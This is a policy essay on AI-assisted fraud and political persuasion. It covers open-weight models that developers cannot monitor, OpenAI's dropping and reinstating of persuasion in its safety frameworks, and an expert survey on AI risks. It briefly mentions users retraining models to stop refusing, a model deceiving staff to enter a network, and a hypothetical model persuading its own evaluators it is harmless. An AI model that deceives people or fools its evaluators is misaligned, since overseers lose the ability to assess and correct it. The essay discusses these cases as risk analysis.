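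These tests measure what a determined person can get out of a tool, not how often anyone did so during the campaign or whether the results fooled voters. If every chatbot had refused, the sponsors of that year's AI-made ads could have paid a studio to make them.

### Models that nobody monitors

All of this assumes that the abuser uses a model on the developer's computers. But many developers publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own machine, where the developer has no conversations to scan and no account to close. Users can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests, and the developer can't withdraw it once copies have spread.

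Free models lag some months behind the best, but this hardly matters for much diffuse misuse. Models that are now several years old could already write a plausible fake email from a bank. A better model may make a scam cheaper or a fake more convincing, but the older ones will still work as long as people fall for what they produce.

So a ban prevents less harm than the abuser was causing:

harm prevented = harm with the banned model − harm with the best alternative

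The hypothetical phone scammers made $2 million a year without AI and $6 million with it. If they could switch to a free model and still make $5.5 million, closing their account would save victims $500,000 a year, but the scammers would still make $3.5 million more than they did without AI. If the free model were much worse and they made only $3 million with it, closing the account would save victims $3 million.

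Real abusers seem to think commercial models are worth some trouble. OpenAI doesn't offer its services in Russia, so the operators there had to disguise their location, and the Iranians did the same. They presumably wouldn't have bothered if a free model had suited them equally well. A gang that runs its own models needs equipment and somebody who understands it. Commercial models' advantage in convenience will shrink as free models get easier to use.

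Existing law and platform rules, unlike usage policies, don't depend on which model the abuser chose. A British bank owes the same refund whether a commercial chatbot, a free model or a human wrote the scam, and a platform can remove a fraudulent advertisement without knowing how it was made. Similarly, the editors who published the Iranian articles could have caught the fake reporters by checking who their contributors were. Such checks are slow work for a weekly paper with a small staff, and no AI developer can do them on the paper's behalf.

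## Should AI developers treat these harms as a catastrophic risk?

AI developers enforce usage policies after they release a model, but their safety frameworks apply earlier. If tests find a dangerous ability, the developer has to add safeguards before release or hold the model back. Developers disagree about whether these frameworks should cover fraud and political manipulation, and OpenAI has changed its position twice since 2023.

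### How OpenAI dropped persuasion and brought it back

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, covered persuasion along with cyberattacks, weapons and models that act on their own. OpenAI graded each risk from low to critical and said it would not release a model graded above medium. It set a very high threshold for critical persuasion. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that a model would reach it if it could get "almost anyone" to act on a belief against their own interest.

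In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) announced that the company would instead handle persuasion through the Model Spec (its rules for how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI would stop assessing models for persuasion before release. OpenAI also didn't make persuasion a "research category", its label for abilities it studies because they might later need full tracking.

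OpenAI's reasons were that many of the problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions and that the risk doesn't meet the framework's criteria. It did not say which criterion persuasion fails.

OpenAI brought manipulation back in May 2026 as one of four systemic risks in the Frontier Governance Framework it wrote for regulators. For the other three (cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control), OpenAI estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and describes three tiers of increasingly dangerous ability. It has no tiers for manipulation, calls its approach to that risk "exploratory", and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

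The missing tiers matter because OpenAI reviews a risk's tiers when it decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. A model could become twice as persuasive as the last one without crossing any threshold OpenAI has set. The Preparedness Framework also remains in force, so OpenAI treats manipulation as a systemic risk in the document it wrote for regulators but leaves it off its own list of the gravest risks.

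Neither document clearly covers fraud. A scam distorts the victim's behaviour, so it might fit the opening words of OpenAI's definition of harmful manipulation, but all the examples concern public opinion and democracy. Theft appears under loss of control, where the model itself commits the crime. A person using ChatGPT to write scam messages to pensioners doesn't obviously fit either category.

### What Europe and other developers decided

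European officials had a similar argument. Goldman and Kahn reported in April 2025 that some members of the European Parliament objected to the latest draft of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The draft made it voluntary to test a model for its potential to spread disinformation and undermine democracy, which the code had previously required. The final code does include a category for harmful manipulation. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules for these models. This is probably why manipulation reappeared in OpenAI's paperwork, since the evidence on persuasion had not led OpenAI to change its own list.

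When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, Mowshowitz wrote that similar frameworks at other companies had never included it. Google DeepMind set a threshold for harmful manipulation later in 2025. Meta's 2025 framework listed large-scale fraud as a catastrophic outcome.

Meta's decision is awkward for OpenAI because the two companies use much the same test but disagreed about whether mass fraud passes it. According to Mowshowitz, Meta was the first to propose the "instantaneous or irremediable" test that OpenAI uses. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that Meta's framework influenced its criteria.

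### Do fraud and persuasion meet OpenAI's criteria?

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets all five of the company's criteria. The table applies these criteria to fraud and persuasion, using the evidence on losses, elections and opinion experiments.

| Criterion | Mass fraud | Mass political persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible: someone can describe how the model would lead to severe harm | Yes | Yes, through close elections or weakened institutions |
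| Measurable: tests can track the potential for that harm | Poorly, because losses depend on victims and banks | In part, because experiments measure changed opinions but not reach |
| Severe: thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost | Possible but unproven | Only by indirect routes |
| Net new: impossible at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Arguably, because AI makes it cheaper | Arguably, for the same reason |
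| Instantaneous or irremediable | Mostly not | Disputed |

On these criteria, leaving both out is defensible, but OpenAI doesn't apply them equally strictly to every risk. It tracks cybersecurity, where a model reaches the "high" threshold if it removes the bottlenecks that limit how much attackers can do. OpenAI's concern is that such a model would scale up "the volume of existing cyberattacks". This is diffuse misuse, because it means more ordinary attacks, most of which the victims would recover from. If that can amount to severe harm, it is hard to see why an increase in ordinary fraud can't.

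The best defence of treating hacking differently from fraud is that hacking is easier to test. An evaluator can set up a well-protected network and see whether the model breaks in, but nobody has a similar test for whether a model would raise the world's fraud losses. Hacking can also cause a sudden disaster, such as a power grid shutdown, which fraud rarely does.

Deception still appears in the framework under the research category of long-range autonomy, a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI's description of this category includes tricking people when a cyberattack requires it. So OpenAI studies whether a model could deceive an employee to get into a network, but the framework doesn't cover a person using the same model to deceive a million voters.

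### What 272 experts thought

Saeri and colleagues asked experts to judge 24 AI risks, which listed false information, disinformation and fraud separately. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasoning and may then revise their answers. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three.

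Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, first assuming business as usual, then assuming that companies and governments made "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

Under business as usual, the experts gave an average probability of 12.8 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 8.9 to 18.1) that false or misleading information would cause a catastrophe by 2030. That put it among the five most severe risks. But this category covers falsehoods that AI produces inadvertently, such as a chatbot giving someone the wrong dose of a medicine, so the figure isn't an estimate for deliberate misuse.

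In the published results, all 24 risks kept a probability of at least 5 per cent with pragmatic efforts in place, and only five stayed above 10 per cent. Neither disinformation nor fraud, both forms of deliberate misuse, was among those five, so the experts put each at between 5 and 10 per cent, and they expected worse outcomes without such efforts. Disinformation also worried many of the experts who hadn't rated it in detail, as 22.1 per cent of the whole panel named it among their top three concerns.

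The experts' written comments suggest that some of them mixed up the categories. One justified a rating for inadvertent falsehoods by citing scam losses, which the expert estimated at about $10 billion a year in Australia alone. Australia's own figure for 2024 was A$2.0 billion.

Another expert wrote that AI scams already exceeded a catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year, apparently by spreading the survey's $100 billion threshold over five years. That reading is reasonable, but the claim goes beyond the evidence. A rough projection from American complaints suggests that AI adds $6 billion to $12 billion a year to fraud losses, which would total $30 billion to $60 billion over five years.

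A total of $30 billion to $60 billion falls between two categories on the survey's scale, because "severe" losses ended at $10 billion and "catastrophic" ones began at $100 billion. The gap arose when Saeri and colleagues tested the survey on six experts and raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion, because some risks were already costing more than that every year. Under the original threshold, cybercrime would already have counted as catastrophic.

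Raising the threshold didn't settle how much of the harm to blame on AI. In a comment on Slattery (2026), *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a forum post by one of the researchers, Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered harm from all causes, not just AI. If they would change little, AI may have become associated with the risks only because people now use it for nearly everything, without having increased them. This is the baseline problem again, which the survey wasn't designed to solve.

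### How much weight can the survey bear?

A simple calculation shows why nobody should take the probabilities literally. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and the other six had at least 5 per cent. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least

1 − 0.90^18 × 0.95^6 ≈ 0.89

or 89 per cent. Saeri and colleagues warn against this kind of inference, because the risks are probably correlated and they never asked about the combined chance. They describe the figures as summaries of belief, not as frequencies that anyone has checked against events. An average can also hide a deep split. If nine experts out of 71 were certain of a catastrophe and the rest thought it impossible, the average would be about 12.7 per cent.

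Forecasters with a record of accurate predictions tend to give much lower probabilities. In earlier tournaments, they put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent. But they were judging a far worse event, in which 800 million people die, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the definition and how much from the experts' pessimism.

The panel may have been somewhat pessimistic. Some members volunteered through a public form, and only a fifth of the 826 people whom the researchers could track from invitation to completion finished the survey. People who specialise in a risk may also worry about it more than others do. Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which has an interest in who bears the cost of scams, paid for the work and reviewed its design. The researchers say the bank had no influence on the analysis or results.

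MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the survey, argues that most established approaches to managing risk would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. The argument holds for a dam, because engineers can estimate its chance of failure from the behaviour of other dams. It is weaker here because the 10 per cent is an average of opinions, given on a scale with a gap in it.

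The experts agreed more about who should act. For almost every risk, they gave the highest responsibility to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. One compared developers to social media companies, arguing that it is better to intervene there than with the individuals who share false stories. But another argued that the companies that deploy AI are more to blame for polluting public debate, because they choose the audience, settings and targeting. A third thought that holding regulators responsible for fraud was like holding judges responsible for crime.

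This result is easy to overinterpret. The researchers used a single score to cover whether an organisation ought to act, whether it can, and whether it contributes to the harm. They didn't ask which measures would work. Only nine of the experts said they worked for a leading AI company and 12 for a government, so the two groups that received most of the responsibility had little input.

A developer can also accept responsibility for fraud without calling it catastrophic. According to the University of Queensland (2026), where several of the researchers work, the experts worried that false information and scams could reshape business and society even without a catastrophe. If they are right, developers have good reason to act even if no one can show that the harm will reach $100 billion.

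### The case for leaving these harms out

Goldman and Kahn quote an anonymous safety researcher, unconnected with OpenAI, who thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through the terms of service. He said persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a vaguer, more ambivalent risk than help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack.

He is right that a chatbot's ability to persuade can do good as well as harm. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with a chatbot could lead people to question conspiracy theories, and a persuasive chatbot could also help a doctor who wants patients to take their medicine. By contrast, a beginner has no harmless reason to want step-by-step help with a biological weapon, so a developer can block such help with little effect on anyone else.

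A developer can test whether a new model is slightly more persuasive than the old one, but it can't test in advance how many people a propagandist will reach, which matters more. Suppose people's answers on a 100-point opinion scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, an invented but realistic figure. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the new model moves people two points more than the old one, the developer would need about 2,450 participants for each model. That is a large experiment, but academics have run much larger ones, and it would be a small expense for a company that trains such models.

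Fraud is harder still, because it doesn't depend on a single ability that the developer can look for. A scammer needs to write a friendly message, translate it, keep up a conversation and perhaps clone a voice, all of which are ordinary features that millions of honest customers use. If the threshold were the ability to write a convincing email, no capable model could be released, but a much higher threshold wouldn't stop any releases.

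Even a well-chosen threshold might achieve little, because one more model adds little to what scammers can already do. OpenAI's framework has a clause for this problem in its tracked risks. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, as long as it says so publicly, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more careful than the other developer. Such a release would be an emergency if the risk were weapons, but it is already normal for fraud, because free models that can write a scam are in circulation.

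OpenAI says it set a high bar for severe harm so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it has other teams and rules for lesser harms. If a framework covers everything from nerve agents to romance scams, the people who run it will spend most of their time on the scams, because scams happen every day.

### The case for including them

Several experts Goldman and Kahn interviewed disliked OpenAI's decision. Oren Etzioni, founder of an organisation that makes tools to counter AI-manipulated media, called it a mistake given how persuasive the models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, said it ignored context, since persuasion may be extremely dangerous to children, to people who know little about AI, and in authoritarian states. These harms are serious, but a danger to a particular child is a stronger argument for consumer protection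 than for a catastrophic-risk category.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology made the stronger criticism that it would be troubling if companies gave a risk lower priority just as their systems were getting closer to posing it. The timing partly supports her. In the same article, Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe still called AI's persuasive power in politics "a contested issue". The largest experiments appeared later that year, so OpenAI had stopped testing for this ability shortly before the evidence for it became much better.

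Mowshowitz objects to the reasoning behind the decision. He agrees that a harm can reasonably be left out if people can deal with it after it starts, but he doubts that this will remain true of persuasion. Unlike the victim of a bank scam, who wants the money back, someone persuaded by a machine doesn't want the persuasion undone and may resist people who try to undo it. In his most extreme case, a model could persuade its own evaluators that it wasn't persuasive. He concludes that OpenAI is preparing for today's mundane persuasion, when the purpose of a preparedness framework is to track risks long before they become problems.

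The experiments give him limited support so far. Even the chatbots that beat professional persuaders lost most of their effect within ten months, which falls far short of getting almost anyone to act against their own interest. But his argument is about future models and doesn't require today's to be dangerous. If models are still far from the threshold, a developer needs few resources to keep measuring how far.

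Developers also see things that others can't. A bank sees one suspicious payment and a police force sees one victim, but a company like OpenAI can see a group of linked accounts writing to people in a dozen countries. This is an argument for monitoring, which developers already do under their usage policies. A safety framework adds a procedure. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the results for tracked risks, the board's safety committee oversees the decisions, and the company publishes its findings for major releases. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, so it no longer goes through these steps.

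Developers can't monitor models whose weights they publish, so they can only test those models for persuasion before release. OpenAI's framework treats publishing the weights as a change that can require a new assessment. The same reasoning should apply to manipulation, and the Frontier Governance Framework's preference for later monitoring doesn't address models that developers can't monitor.

Small uplifts from many models can add up to a large one, even if each developer is right that its own model makes little difference. Peter Slattery of MIT, one of the survey's researchers, told the University of Queensland that competition gives companies and governments little incentive to slow down or invest enough in safety, and that laws and treaties may become necessary. For diffuse misuse, though, the speed of development is less of a problem than the fact that nobody is adding up developers'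 separate contributions.

### Options between a release threshold and a usage policy

It makes sense to treat persuasion and fraud differently, because these arguments don't all support the same conclusion for both. A developer can measure how persuasive a model is before release but can't say how much harm would follow, whereas fraud does measurable harm that no test before release would predict.

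OpenAI's existing research categories would suit persuasion. For risks in these categories, the company commits to developing tests, studying how the harm might occur and publishing summaries where it can, but it doesn't make releases depend on the results. The categories also cover abilities that do no direct harm but could weaken other safeguards, which is close to what Mowshowitz fears from a very persuasive model. OpenAI could then set a trigger for further precautions that doesn't require proof that an election will go wrong. For example, if a new model shifted people's opinions three points more than its predecessor did, the company would have to monitor political use more closely for the first few months or delay publishing the weights.

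For fraud, a better option would be for developers to report the total harm. Under OpenAI's procedures for safety incidents, staff detect possible incidents, investigate each one separately and decide whether the law requires a report. If there were a hundred thousand small scams, possibly none of them would qualify. Under aggregate-harm reporting, each developer would tell a regulator every few months how much fraud and covert propaganda it had found, in which languages and against which countries. The regulator could add up the figures across companies and compare them with losses reported by banks.

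A random sample of conversations would give a better estimate of misuse than a count of banned accounts, which leaves out whatever the company missed. Suppose investigators check 100,000 conversations and find 20 that look like fraud, or 0.02 per cent. On a service with a billion conversations a month, that implies about 200,000 such conversations, with a margin of error from roughly 120,000 to 310,000. If the rate doubled after a new model came out, the company would have evidence of a problem that individual complaints could never provide.

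The estimate would still leave out careful swindlers whose requests look like anyone else's. Producing it would also require people or software to read the conversations of customers who had done nothing wrong, so the rules would need to limit who sees the sample and how long they keep it. Counting conversations also wouldn't measure losses, since one message in a long investment scam may cost a victim more than a thousand phishing emails.

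A legislator could go further and replace the single-incident clause with a yearly total, so that a developer would have to act if its model contributed to $1 billion of fraud in twelve months. That would close the gap in California's law, but it would require working out how much of the fraud each model caused, which nobody can yet do even for AI as a whole. Reporting would have to come first, because a court would need several years of comparable figures to make the calculation.

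Reporting gives companies a reason not to search hard for fraud, because a company that searches harder will find more and look worse than one that hardly searches. A regulator could weaken this incentive by setting the sample size and having outsiders check the same conversations. It could also initially publish only the combined total, so that no company is punished for looking first.
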